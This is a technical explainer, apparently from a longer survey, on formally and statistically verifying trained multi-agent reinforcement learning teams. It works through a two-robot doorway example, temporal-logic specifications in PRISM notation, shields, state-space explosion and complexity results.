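# Verifying Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems at Scale

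## Trained teams of agents and what it means to verify them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Each agent observes its surroundings and chooses actions, and in current work it is usually a neural network. Typical applications are drone swarms, vehicle fleets, warehouse robots and computer games. Verifying a trained team means finding out whether it meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, such as a rule that two drones never occupy the same cell of airspace.

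In formal methods, the part of computer science that reasons about programs mathematically, verification means proof. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers formal proof as well as searching for failures in simulation, estimating how probable failures are, and monitoring a system while it runs. Trained teams need all of these methods because few of them are small enough for a complete proof.

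### From one agent to a team

At each time step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation of its environment, picks an action and gets a reward, a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. An episode is one run of the system from start to end, and the horizon is the maximum number of time steps in an episode. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the average of Σ γ^t R_t over many episodes. R_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Verification usually begins after training, when the policy no longer changes.

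The usual mathematical model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

With several agents, the environment responds to all of them at once. The joint state is a full description of the environment and all agents at one moment. The joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists what each of the n agents does at that moment, and the transition function becomes

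T(s, **a**, s′) = Pr(s′ | s, **a**),

the probability that the joint state s gives way to s′ when the agents together take **a**. No agent controls this outcome alone, since the same action can lead to different places depending on what the others do.

A stochastic game is a model of this kind in which each agent can have its own reward function. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) distinguishes turn-based games from concurrent ones, in which players choose simultaneously and independently. Concurrent games are more realistic for robots that move at the same time. The agents' rewards may conflict directly, as between an attacker and a defender in computer security, or they may only differ. In a cooperative team, all agents can receive the same reward. This promotes coordination but makes it hard to tell which agent earned the result (Gross,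 Betten and Spieker, 2026, *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Separate rewards for individual performance avoid this problem but may conflict with the team's goal.

Real robots also see only part of the scene. The standard model for cooperative teams with partial views is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines it using states, joint actions and the transition function above. The model also has one reward for the whole team and an observation function, which gives the probability of what the agents see after each joint action. All agents choose their actions at the same time, each based on its own local view.

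An agent often needs more information than a single observation provides. For example, a robot whose view of a door is briefly blocked should remember that another robot was standing there. A local policy in a Dec-POMDP can therefore take the agent's whole history of observations and actions as input. Recurrent neural networks approximate this history with a hidden state, an internal memory that summarises what the agent has seen. Amato warns that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. But memory complicates verification, because the same robot in the same place with the same view may act differently on two occasions. The joint policy combines the policies of all agents into one rule for the team.

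Most such teams learn by centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use information that the agents will not have later, such as the true state, the other agents' policies or an estimate of how well the whole team is placed. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. Centralised training typically happens in a simulator, according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). This makes verification easier because the developer has every network and usually still has the simulator. But the system to verify is the decentralised one, in which the agents act without any central estimate used in training.

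### Two robots at a doorway

Two robots, A and B, arrive at opposite sides of a doorway one robot wide. At each time step, each robot chooses to go or wait without first observing the other's choice.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | Collision | A passes, and B can follow |
| **A waits** | B passes, and A can follow | Nothing changes |

The scene is a standard test in robot navigation. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh et al., 2025) classes it as contention for a resource that only one robot can use at a time. Two robots that approach symmetrically have the same incentives and information, and it is equally good for either to go first. Unless something breaks the symmetry, they can deadlock, with both waiting, or oscillate.

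Training can build this symmetry in. A common shortcut, which Gross and colleagues include in their tests, is to train a single network on the experience of all agents and give each agent a copy. If two robots with copies of the same network see and remember the same things and use no randomness, they must choose the same action, so either both go or both wait.

The doorway also shows why checking the agents one at a time can fail. "Go" is harmless if the other robot waits and causes a collision if it does not, so the action cannot be classed as safe or unsafe on its own. A designer could forbid each robot to go while the other stands at the door, but two robots that obeyed would wait forever. Gross and colleagues use "coordination failure" for trouble caused by agents' incompatible choices rather than by one agent's inability to act well in isolation. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement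 Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) formalises the cooperative problem agent by agent, counting the team as failing if at least one agent's network can produce an unsafe output. It leaves open when such separate checks are enough to guarantee the team's safety.

### Four kinds of evidence

There are four kinds of evidence about a trained team, which differ in what the engineer needs to have and what a good result implies.

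| Evidence | What it needs | What it can conclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about a model | A written model of the environment and access to the policies; the weights, for proofs about a network alone | The specification holds in every case the model contains | Whether the model matches the real system |
| Statistical estimate | A simulator that can run the policies | The failure rate lies within a stated margin, at a stated confidence | Conditions outside the sample; very rare failures |
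| Found counterexample | A simulator; access to the networks can speed the search | The system can fail, and how | Almost everything, if the search finds nothing |
| Run-time enforcement | A rule for which actions are unsafe, and control over the actions | The blocked failures cannot happen, if the rule is right | Whether the policies do their job well |

Suppose that each robot at the doorway tosses a fair coin at every step, going on heads and waiting on tails, until one of them is through. At each step, the robots collide with probability 1/4. With probability 1/2 exactly one passes, and the other can then follow safely. With probability 1/4 both wait and toss again. The probability that they ever collide is therefore (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3. This calculation is a small proof about a model. Once the policies make every choice, only chance remains, and the result is an induced Markov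 chain whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Model checking automates such proofs by exhaustively checking a specification against a mathematical model. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) applies it to trained agents. The engineer writes the environment in the input language of PRISM, a model checker for systems with probabilities, and the tool runs the networks to get their action in each state that the team can reach.

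A more modest kind of proof concerns only the network and needs no model of the environment. Given the weights, a solver can show that a robot's network never selects "go" for any sensor reading in a certain range. Marzari and colleagues describe these step-wise checks as the most mature tools in the field, but the checks cannot show what a series of individually acceptable actions leads to.

A statistical estimate is easier to set up. Running the coin-tossing robots through 1,000 simulated episodes and counting the collisions will usually give a figure within three percentage points of one third. The simulator can be a black box. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, covers methods that need only such a simulator, some to estimate the probability of failure and others to look for single failures.

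A single run in which both robots go is a counterexample to the requirement that they never collide, but it is only weak evidence against a requirement that they collide in fewer than one episode in a hundred. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, note that falsification, the deliberate search for violations, is effective at finding bugs but guarantees nothing when it finds none. A model checker either confirms that the whole model meets the specification or returns a run that violates it.

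Run-time enforcement leaves the policies unchanged and adds a component, called a shield, that can override their actions. A shield that holds robot B back whenever robot A goes would prevent every collision at the doorway, whatever the coins show. It would not help when both robots wait, and it needs access to both choices before they take effect. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews the ways to build shields. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) observe in *VESPA* that shielding moves the burden of proof to the shield, which must itself be provably safe and stay in place after deployment.

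Published results often mix these kinds of evidence, so their claims need to be separated. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, replaced the networks controlling simulated drones with decision trees, which chose the same action as the networks about 98% of the time. For seven drones, model checking the trees gave a collision probability of 0.41%, while simulation gave 0.38%. The close match makes the analysis a credible guide to the networks' behavior, but not a proof about it.

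### Sound, complete and over-approximate

A verification method is sound if it never calls a system safe when the model it checks is unsafe. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it recognises every safe model as safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would be sound but useless. Methods that are both sound and complete exist for many neural networks, but Marzari and colleagues explain that the computation they need grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Many tools are therefore sound but incomplete.

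They do this by over-approximation, which means computing a set that contains every behaviour the system can show and perhaps some it cannot. If the set contains no unsafe behaviour, the system is safe. An unsafe behaviour in the set may be a false alarm, because the system may never show it.

Two robots need to pass through a doorway, and their joint policy always sends exactly one through first. After one step, either A is in the doorway and B is outside, or the reverse. A tool that records each robot's possible positions separately omits this dependence between their positions, which is what makes the policy safe. Since either robot may be in the doorway, the tool includes the case where both are there and reports a collision that can never occur.

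How much this matters varies with the system and the tool. König and colleagues checked decision-tree policies for single-agent control problems by computing, step by step, regions that contain all reachable states. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the typical excess in one step was at most 0.02% of a region's width, but the excess accumulates over many steps. In another task, where a car must build up speed to escape a valley, 98.6% of the starting regions for which the tool found no proof contained a real failure, so false alarms were rare.

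A soundness guarantee also holds only for the model the tool uses. If that model assumes robots stop instantly, a sound tool may certify a policy that causes collisions on a slippery floor. König and colleagues list the same limits for their proofs, which require known dynamics and cover a fixed number of steps.

### Why a high average reward is not verification

Developers normally judge a policy by its average return over test episodes. König and colleagues tested how well this average indicates safety in CartPole, where it should work well. The agent earns a reward at every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, so the reward fully covers the safety requirement. They took six policies with an average return of at least 490 out of 500 and tried to prove each one safe for 200 steps. No proof succeeded, and for one policy the proof covered only 27 steps. A policy may still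 be safe without a proof, since the verifier may raise a false alarm or run out of memory. However, the researchers found actual failures in two of the six policies. One of these failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. At that rate, a test of 1,000 episodes has roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a failure.

An average hides such cases because good episodes far outnumber them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argued that standard tests are very inefficient at detecting rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. In a team, the rare case may be a combination of agents' positions or memories that are each harmless on their own.

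The reward may also leave out or give too little weight to something the designer cares about. Suppose a team of two robots earns 10 points when both get through a doorway, loses 1 point for each step of delay and loses 100 for a collision. A cautious team that always takes three extra steps scores 7. A hasty team that never delays, and collides in one episode out of a hundred, averages 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. Training that correctly maximises the average reward will therefore select the hasty team.

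There is larger-scale evidence from video games. In 2021 Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote down 42 properties that characterise safe behaviour in 31 Atari games and found that the best agents then available violated most of them. A larger penalty can repair some of these mismatches, but some requirements cannot be expressed as a reward. Gross gives the example of requiring certain events to happen in a particular order, which needs a language that can describe behaviour over time, such as temporal logic.

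## Writing down what the team must and must not do

An engineer usually starts with a requirement like "the robots should not collide at the doorway". Nobody can check this until the engineer specifies the event, the time span, the acceptable probability, the allowed starting states and the assumptions about everyone else in the scene.

The event must be a condition that a program can evaluate as true or false in any joint state. In their drone study, Farooq and Iqbal count a collision when two drones occupy the same grid cell. This is easy to compute, but it misses the case where two robots swap neighbouring cells in a single step, which would mean driving through each other. At a narrow doorway, the definition should also cover swaps.

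A limit on the probability of collision needs a time span because risk accumulates. If two robots collide in 0.1% of their encounters and meet 1,000 times a day, the chance of at least one collision in a day is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, assuming the encounters are independent. A limit of 0.1% is therefore far stricter when it applies to a whole day than to a single encounter.

Starting states include positions and, for recurrent policies, hidden states. A robot that keeps its hidden state from the last job may behave differently from one that the operator has just reset. Other agents may run the same trained policies, follow a known random pattern, like simulated pedestrians, or do anything at all.

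A complete version could be: "Both robots run the released networks, and nobody else is in the corridor. The robots can start anywhere in the corridor, with cleared memory. From every such start, the probability that they collide within 200 steps is at most 1%."

### Formulas for collision, completion and deadlock

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs of a system. Its basic statements are conditions on one state, such as "collision", and its operators specify when those conditions hold. F means "now or at some later step", G means "at every step from now on", and X means "at the next step". "a U b" means that a holds until b becomes true, and that b eventually does become true. Many papers write ◇ for F and □ for G. A bound can follow an operator, so F<=200 means "within 200 steps".

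*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) applies LTL to teams of neural networks with memory. There, a system satisfies a formula only if every possible run from every allowed start satisfies it. The formula `G !"collision"` means "at every step, there is no collision", so it fails if even one possible run contains a collision.

Many requirements tolerate a few bad runs. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) gives the example of requiring that 99% of runs eventually answer each request. This concerns the runs as a group, so a logic of single runs cannot express it. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds an operator P, which compares the probability of a behaviour with a threshold. In the notation of the model checker PRISM, the doorway needs three formulas:

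| Requirement | Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | `P<=0.01 [ F<=200 "collision" ]` | The probability that the robots collide within 200 steps is at most 1% |
| Completion | `P>=0.95 [ F<=200 "both_through" ]` | The probability that both robots get through within 200 steps is at least 95% |
| No deadlock | `P<=0.02 [ F G "stuck" ]` | The probability that the robots at some point become stuck and stay stuck forever is at most 2% |

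The engineer defines the labels shown in quotation marks. Here "stuck" marks every state in which neither robot is moving and at least one still has to pass. PRISM's *Property Specification*, the manual page for this notation, uses the same F G pattern for an error that nobody ever repairs. Writing `P=?` instead of a threshold makes the tool return the probability itself.

PCTL does not allow two temporal operators in a row inside one P, so the deadlock formula is an LTL formula inside a PCTL operator, a combination PRISM accepts. The pure PCTL version is `P<=0.02 [ F P>=1 [ G "stuck" ] ]`. It requires that the probability of reaching a state from which the robots will stay stuck with probability 1 is at most 2%. In a finite Markov chain, both versions give the same answer.

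PRISM's built-in label "deadlock" would be the wrong one to use for two robots that wait forever, because their state has a next state, which is itself. The label marks model states that have no next state, often because of a modelling error, and PRISM by default repairs them by adding a loop from the state to itself.

"In every run" and "with probability 1" are also different requirements. In one possible run of the coin-tossing robots, both toss tails forever, so the LTL formula `F ("both_through" | "collision")` fails. But that run has probability zero, so `P>=1 [ F ("both_through" | "collision") ]` holds.

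Time bounds affect what a computer can check. Hosseini and colleagues study systems whose states are real numbers. They prove that, for these systems, an algorithm can settle every formula with a time bound, but no algorithm can settle all formulas without time bounds. A practical substitute for "forever" in the deadlock formula is a long fixed wait, such as 50 steps in a row, which a simulation can also observe.

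### Safety, progress and coordination

A safety property requires that something bad does not happen. A progress property, usually called a liveness property, requires that something good does happen. Four simple teams show why the doorway example needs both properties. A collision ends the run.

| Team | Probability of collision | Probability that both get through | Probability of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
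| Both always wait | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both always go | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both toss coins | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A goes first, then B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A team that never moves would pass a check for collisions alone, and training under a heavy collision penalty could well produce such a team.

Coordination properties concern how the agents' actions fit together. For example, `P>=0.99 [ "b_outside" U "a_clear" ]` means that, with probability at least 99%, B stays outside until A has cleared the doorway. A team in which B always goes first fails this property, although it is just as safe and fast. Such a property is worth adding only if it matters how the agents cooperate, for instance because A carries urgent deliveries.

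Coordination formulas often contain an "if", which makes them easy to get wrong. One formula in Farooq and Iqbal's study is `F ("found" => F "team_aware")`, where => means "implies". It is meant to require that when a drone finds a target, its teammates learn of it. But an implication is true whenever its first part is false, so any run that begins before a drone has found a target satisfies the formula at its first step, even if no drone ever tells the others anything. Replacing the first F with G would make the requirement apply at every step.

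### When every agent obeys its own rule

The collision formula is a joint property because its truth depends on where both robots are. Checking it requires a model or simulator of the whole team. The agent-by-agent definition in the survey by Marzari and colleagues is cheaper to check. Formally, the team fails if and only if

there is an agent i and a feasible hidden state hᵢ such that fᵢ(hᵢ, oᵢ) ∈ Y.

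Here fᵢ is the agent's network, oᵢ is its current observation, and Y is the set of outputs that break the rule. "Feasible" means that the agent could have this memory at that point. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same idea in RNN-ProVe, a method for estimating how often recurrent policies misbehave. They state that the system has no violation if every agent meets its own constraint. This allows separate checks to run in parallel, and it suits some tasks well. In their box-pushing test, for example, both agents must push when they stand in front of the box, which is one local rule for each agent.

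A natural local rule at the doorway is "never enter an occupied doorway". If both robots arrive, see that the doorway is empty and enter at the same time, they collide. Neither has broken the rule, so by this definition the team has not failed.

The stricter rule "never go while the other robot stands at the door" prevents the collision but causes the deadlock described earlier. It also rules out some good teams. If A always goes first and B always waits, the robots never collide, but A breaks the rule every time.

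At the doorway, the safe joint actions are (go, wait), (wait, go) and (wait, wait). Local rules give each robot its own list of permitted actions, so they permit every combination of the two lists, including (go, go) if "go" is on both. Separate checks can therefore guarantee safety at that step only if the rules forbid at least one robot from going. A designer can decide in advance that B gives way, or use a traffic light with the local rule "go only on green" and the assumption that the light never shows green to both sides.

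The doorway example partly answers the survey's open question of when separate checks are enough. They are enough when every combination of locally permitted behaviour is safe for the team. Learned coordination often does not meet this condition. Another open question in the survey is how verification should treat coordination that is implicit in the agents' hidden states. For example, two robots might learn to take turns, each going if the other went last. Each robot can have a memory that makes it go. In normal operation they never have those memories at the same time, but separate checks cannot show this.

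### What a coalition can guarantee

Once training has fixed every policy, an engineer only needs to ask how likely each outcome is. But if some participants are human drivers, another company's robots or attackers, the engineer needs to ask what the team can achieve whatever those participants do.

*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes a logic for such questions. The logic extends PCTL with an operator from alternating-time temporal logic that names a coalition of one or more players. For example, `<<A>> P>=0.99 [ F "a_through" ]` means that robot A has a strategy that gets it through with probability at least 99%, whatever robot B does.

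Suppose B can go or wait at every step, and a robot that gets through clears the doorway. Robot A can then meet the requirement by going with probability 1% at each step. If B never goes, A eventually gets through. When B does go, there is a 1% chance that A goes at the same step and they collide. Otherwise B clears the doorway and A follows. With `P>=1`, the formula is false, because B can risk a collision by going at a step where A might go, or wait forever if A never goes. Time limits weaken the guarantee further. Working backwards from the last step shows that with k chances to choose, A can guarantee a success probability of k/(k + 1), which is 1/2 for one chance and 10/11 for ten.

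A true coalition formula shows that a suitable strategy exists, but the trained network may not follow it. Such formulas are therefore useful before training, for checking whether any policy could meet the requirement. To test a particular network against unknown partners, the engineer fixes its policy in the model and leaves the partners' choices open. PRISM then reports a P property as true only if it holds for every way the partners could choose. For example, if robot A tosses coins, the collision probability is 1/3 when robot B also tosses coins and 1/2 in the worst case, when B goes at once.

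"Whatever the others do" includes deliberate sabotage, and assuming sabotage is often too pessimistic. The same logic also has equilibrium properties, in which each participant pursues its own goal and none can gain by changing only its own strategy. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of three cars at an intersection, with small rewards for getting through and large penalties for accidents. In the equilibrium with the highest total score, car 2 yields and the other two proceed. If one of car 2's scores is changed to represent a reckless driver, the other two yield instead. An equilibrium result is therefore reliable only if the assumptions about what the others want are correct.

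### Common errors

Some developers use the reward as the specification, so their check misses what the reward omits and underweights what it underweights. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions for learned driving and found near-universal flaws. Farooq and Iqbal's drones lose 1 point per collision and gain 100 when the team captures all its targets, whereas the specification allows a collision in at most 1% of episodes.

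A failure probability also means little without the starting distribution. Suppose 1% of starting positions lead to a collision 30% of the time and the rest never do. The average is 0.3%, which meets a 1% limit, but a team that starts in one of the bad positions has a 30% chance of a collision. Farooq and Iqbal place their drones uniformly at random, and they warn that their results do not cover drones that start in a cluster. By default, PRISM requires a formula with a threshold to hold from every initial state, so an engineer who wants the average has to ask for it.

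Per-agent limits are misleading when the harm is counted across the fleet. If each of 50 robots has a 1% chance of injuring someone in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one injury is about 40%. Limiting each robot to 0.02% would keep the fleet at or below 1% even if the risks were not independent, because the chance that at least one robot injures someone is never more than the sum of the individual chances. Marzari and Marchesini use the worst agent's figure for the whole team, which can understate the chance that at least one agent misbehaves. Collision risk depends on the number of pairs, which grows faster than the number of agents. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and Farooq and Iqbal calculate that a 0.03% risk per pair adds up to 1.35%, above their 1% limit for the whole team.

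## Why exhaustive checking fails in large environments

A model checker can give exact answers for the doorway formulas because two robots in a short corridor have few joint states. The same formulas are just as easy to write for ten robots in a warehouse, but the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots.

### Counting the joint states

A robot on a 20 by 20 grid can be in 400 places. A second robot can also be in 400 places, so two robots have 400 × 400 = 160,000 combinations of positions, and N robots have 400^N. Excluding the combinations in which robots share a cell would hardly change these numbers, and a collision check has to include them anyway.

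Position is only part of the joint state. Suppose each robot can also stand still or move in one of four directions, and its last message was one of four. With 400 positions, that makes 400 × 5 × 4 = 8,000 possibilities per robot. A recurrent policy adds a hidden state, usually a list of real numbers. Even if a tool rounded each number in a list of 16 to one bit, it would have to distinguish 2^16 = 65,536 hidden states per robot.

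| Robots | Positions only | With velocity and message | With 16 bits of memory as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160,000 | 6.4 × 10^7 | 2.7 × 10^17 |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10^13 | 3.3 × 10^19 | 4.0 × 10^43 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^39 | 1.6 × 10^87 |

A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would take about three hours to check every combination of positions for five robots, and more than three billion years for ten. Storage becomes a problem even sooner, since storing one bit per combination takes 1.3 terabytes for five robots. In *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros calls this state-space explosion a main drawback of model checking and writes that in practice it limits the method to systems with few agents.

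Joint actions multiply in the same way. Ten robots with five actions each have 5^10, or about 9.8 million, joint actions. If the trained policies are deterministic, the tool has to consider only one of these in each joint state. But if the engineer leaves the partners' choices open, it has to consider every combination of actions the partners could choose.

The explosion in joint states hurts methods that visit or store every one of them. Simulation is largely unaffected because one step of a ten-robot team takes ten network evaluations, and the number of episodes needed for a given margin of error does not depend on the number of joint states. A proof about a single network also avoids enumerating joint states, although the network's input may grow with the team. For example, in Simple Spread, a test task in which n agents must cover n landmarks, each agent observes 4n numbers.

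### What the complexity results cover

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with input size. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. #P is the class of problems that count such certificates. PSPACE allows polynomial memory and unlimited time, and NEXP allows certificates of exponential length. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

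| Question | Answer | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Can a ReLU network give a forbidden output for some input in a region? | NP-complete | One decision by one network |
| How many inputs in the region give a forbidden output? | #P-complete | Exact counts, with inputs rounded to a finite grid |
| Does a Markov chain satisfy a PCTL formula? | Polynomial time | Chains that list every state |
| Does a fixed plan reach its goal with more than a given probability? | PSPACE-complete | Plans that can loop, in environments described by variables |
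| Do neural agents with memory satisfy an LTL formula? | Decidable with time bounds, undecidable without | Exact arithmetic on real numbers |
| Does a Dec-POMDP have a joint policy with at least a given return? | NEXP-complete | Finding a policy, for two or more agents and a limited horizon |

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on its input if it is positive (on) and outputs zero otherwise (off). Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is linear, and linear programming can find a forbidden output or rule it out in polynomial time. But a network with 128 units has 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, on-off patterns. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, used the fact that each pattern can be checked in polynomial time to repair earlier, flawed proofs that deciding whether a network can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete. They also showed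 that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. If the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any number of inputs.

This result explains why complete network verifiers take exponential time in the worst case. It concerns a single decision, so it leaves out the things that make a team hard to verify, such as time, the environment and the other agents.

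A yes-or-no answer does not distinguish a network that fails on one input from a network that fails on most of them. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, therefore study the violation rate, the share of inputs in a region that lead to a forbidden output. Their exact algorithm uses a verifier to check whether the region contains unsafe inputs, safe inputs or both. If it contains both, the algorithm halves the region and repeats the check on each half. For a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1, each rounded to two decimals, it finds 8,951 unsafe inputs out of 10,201, a rate of 87.7%. The algorithm is impractical for even moderately large networks.

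For inputs that are real numbers, the corresponding quantity is the volume of the unsafe region, and measuring it exactly is #P-hard. Marzari and Marchesini prove the same for recurrent policies, where the unsafe region consists of hidden states that lead to a forbidden action. This rules out efficient exact measurement in general, but random sampling can still estimate the unsafe fraction of the input region with little compute. That fraction equals the probability of failure only if all inputs in the region are equally likely, which is seldom true of the observations a robot receives in operation.

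Checking an induced Markov chain takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of robots. Katoen's *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* teaches the standard method, which finds the probability of reaching a state by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. For the coin-tossing robots, the equation is p = 1/4 + p/4, which again gives a collision probability of 1/3. For ten robots on the grid, the chain could have 10^26 states.

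Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, combine a fixed plan with its environment into a Markov chain and ask whether the plan reaches its goal with more than a given probability. Answering this takes polynomial time if the environment's states are listed one by one. If the states are instead described by variables, such as one position per robot, the problem is PSPACE-complete for plans that can loop, even if nothing happens by chance. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) adds that the problem remains hard when only one action is available and the plan has nothing to decide. Fixing the agents' policies therefore does not make a team easy to check when the system is described by variables.

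A short horizon makes evaluation somewhat easier. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) shows that evaluating a compactly written policy over a short horizon is in PP, a class closely related to #P. Littman and colleagues prove that the problem is PP-complete even for plans without loops, so evaluating a short plan exactly can be about as hard as solving the counting problems in #P.

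For neural agents with memory, Hosseini and colleagues check time-bounded formulas by writing out every step as a finite set of linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables, which a solver can always settle eventually. No such guarantee exists without a time bound, because a recurrent network with exact arithmetic can imitate any computer program. Asking whether the network's output ever exceeds a threshold can then amount to asking whether a program ever stops, which no algorithm can decide for all programs. The proof needs only a single agent whose action becomes the next state, so the difficulty does not come from having a team.

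A physical computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a real network has finitely many hidden states and the question is decidable in principle. Exhaustive checking is still impractical when the number of states is similar to those in the last column of the first table. Decidability is less clear for agents without memory. Hosseini and colleagues found an error in a proof, cited by Kouvaros, that even simple reachability is undecidable for neural agents. The proof builds a function with a sudden jump out of continuous operations, which is impossible.

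Papers on multi-agent learning often cite the result that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, which Bernstein, Givan and colleagues prove in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* for two or more agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states. The problem is to decide whether some joint policy earns at least a given return. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, since P and NEXP are known to differ. Because local policies can depend on the whole history, even two observations, two actions and ten decisions give 2,046 histories, and so 2^2046, or about 10^616, local policies for each agent. Verification starts with one joint policy already chosen, so this result helps explain why training is hard but does not directly show that checking the trained policy is hard.

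### Obstacles other than the number of states

A written description of an environment can be used both to generate a next state with the right probability and to calculate the probability of any particular next state, as Littman and colleagues point out for theirs. A game engine or physics simulator can usually only generate next states. This rules out model checking and any proof that follows the system over time, because both require a list of every possible next state. The engineer has to write a separate model, which may have to simplify the original. For example, Hosseini and colleagues had to replace the trigonometric equations of their simulated tasks with piecewise-linear approximations.

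**Long horizons.** When a solver follows a system step by step, the number of variables grows linearly with the number of steps, but the search can grow exponentially. Hosseini and colleagues checked whether a recurrent policy in Lunar Lander, a simulated single-agent landing task, keeps the craft's tilt within given limits. Checking one step took at most 0.1 seconds, four steps took 33 to 39 seconds, and ten took between 6 and 10 minutes. An older method exceeded the 10,000-second time limit at six steps. In Simple Spread, with two and four agents, the time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The doorway requirement covers 200 steps.

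Methods that over-approximate also accumulate errors as the horizon grows. A longer horizon affects simulation less, since an episode twice as long takes about twice as much computation. It hardly affects the analysis of a Markov chain small enough for its states to be listed, because one system of equations can cover an unlimited horizon.

A robot's action helps determine its next observation, whereas an image classifier has no influence on which picture comes next. A small error can lead the robot into a situation where it has little experience and makes a larger error, and Marzari and colleagues warn that such errors can build up over a long run. This weakens checks that cover only a hand-picked region of a network's inputs, since the team of robots may spend its time outside that region.

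In a team, each agent's behavior also affects which situations the others encounter. If robot B always gives way during training, robot A seldom sees B standing in the doorway. Retraining B to be bolder changes what A observes, even though A's network is unchanged. Test cases recorded with the old B may then miss important situations, so the whole team needs new tests whenever a new version of one agent is released.

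A recurrent network can take any list of numbers of the right length as its memory, or hidden state, but only some of these lists can arise from a real history. Marzari and Marchesini measured the difference this makes for a robot that must avoid obstacles on a 4 by 4 grid. The robot chose an undesired action in 1.44% of cases when they counted only reachable hidden states, and in 23.87% when they sampled hidden states uniformly. The second figure is higher because most of the sampled states could never occur. An exact method that used a learned filter to identify reachable hidden states took almost four minutes on this grid. On a 16 by 16 grid, with a hidden state of only 12 numbers, it had not finished after 45 minutes.

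Proofs that over-approximate the hidden state are the most likely to report false failures, because they may include memories that no robot will ever have. Running whole episodes from the start avoids this error because it produces only reachable memories, but it can miss the unusual ones. RNN-ProVe, a faster method, learns to recognise reachable memories from those that occurred during training, so it depends on how varied the training was. In a team, which memories are reachable also depends on a robot's partners. For example, a robot can remember being blocked for 30 steps only if another robot would block it for that long.

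**Rare joint configurations.** Suppose each robot spends 1% of its time in an awkward position, such as turning with its sensor facing a wall, and a failure requires three robots to be in such positions at once. If the robots behave independently, this happens to a given group of three in one time step in a million. Ten robots form 120 such groups, so it happens somewhere among them in about one step in 8,000, and a short test will probably miss it. This affects simulation most, because rarer failures take larger samples to find. Exhaustive methods check rare states as well as common ones, but a large environment has too many states for them to cover. A directed search can help if it has some signal, such as the distance between robots, that shows when it is getting closer to a failure.

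The size of a fleet changes as robots break down, leave to charge or join. A proof or measured failure rate for six robots may not hold for seven. If a requirement must hold for fleets of any size, checking each size in turn never finishes. Kouvaros explains that verifying a system for any number of agents is undecidable in general, even when the agents are identical and built from one template.

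Some systems have a cutoff, which is a team size where checking every team up to that size shows whether a property holds for all larger teams. Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved that cutoffs always exist for one class of agents that act in lockstep, and they verified algorithms for gathering and foraging in robot swarms of any size. Those robots followed written rules, and Kouvaros lists verifying swarms of any size for agents with neural networks as future work.

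### When structure makes a large case manageable

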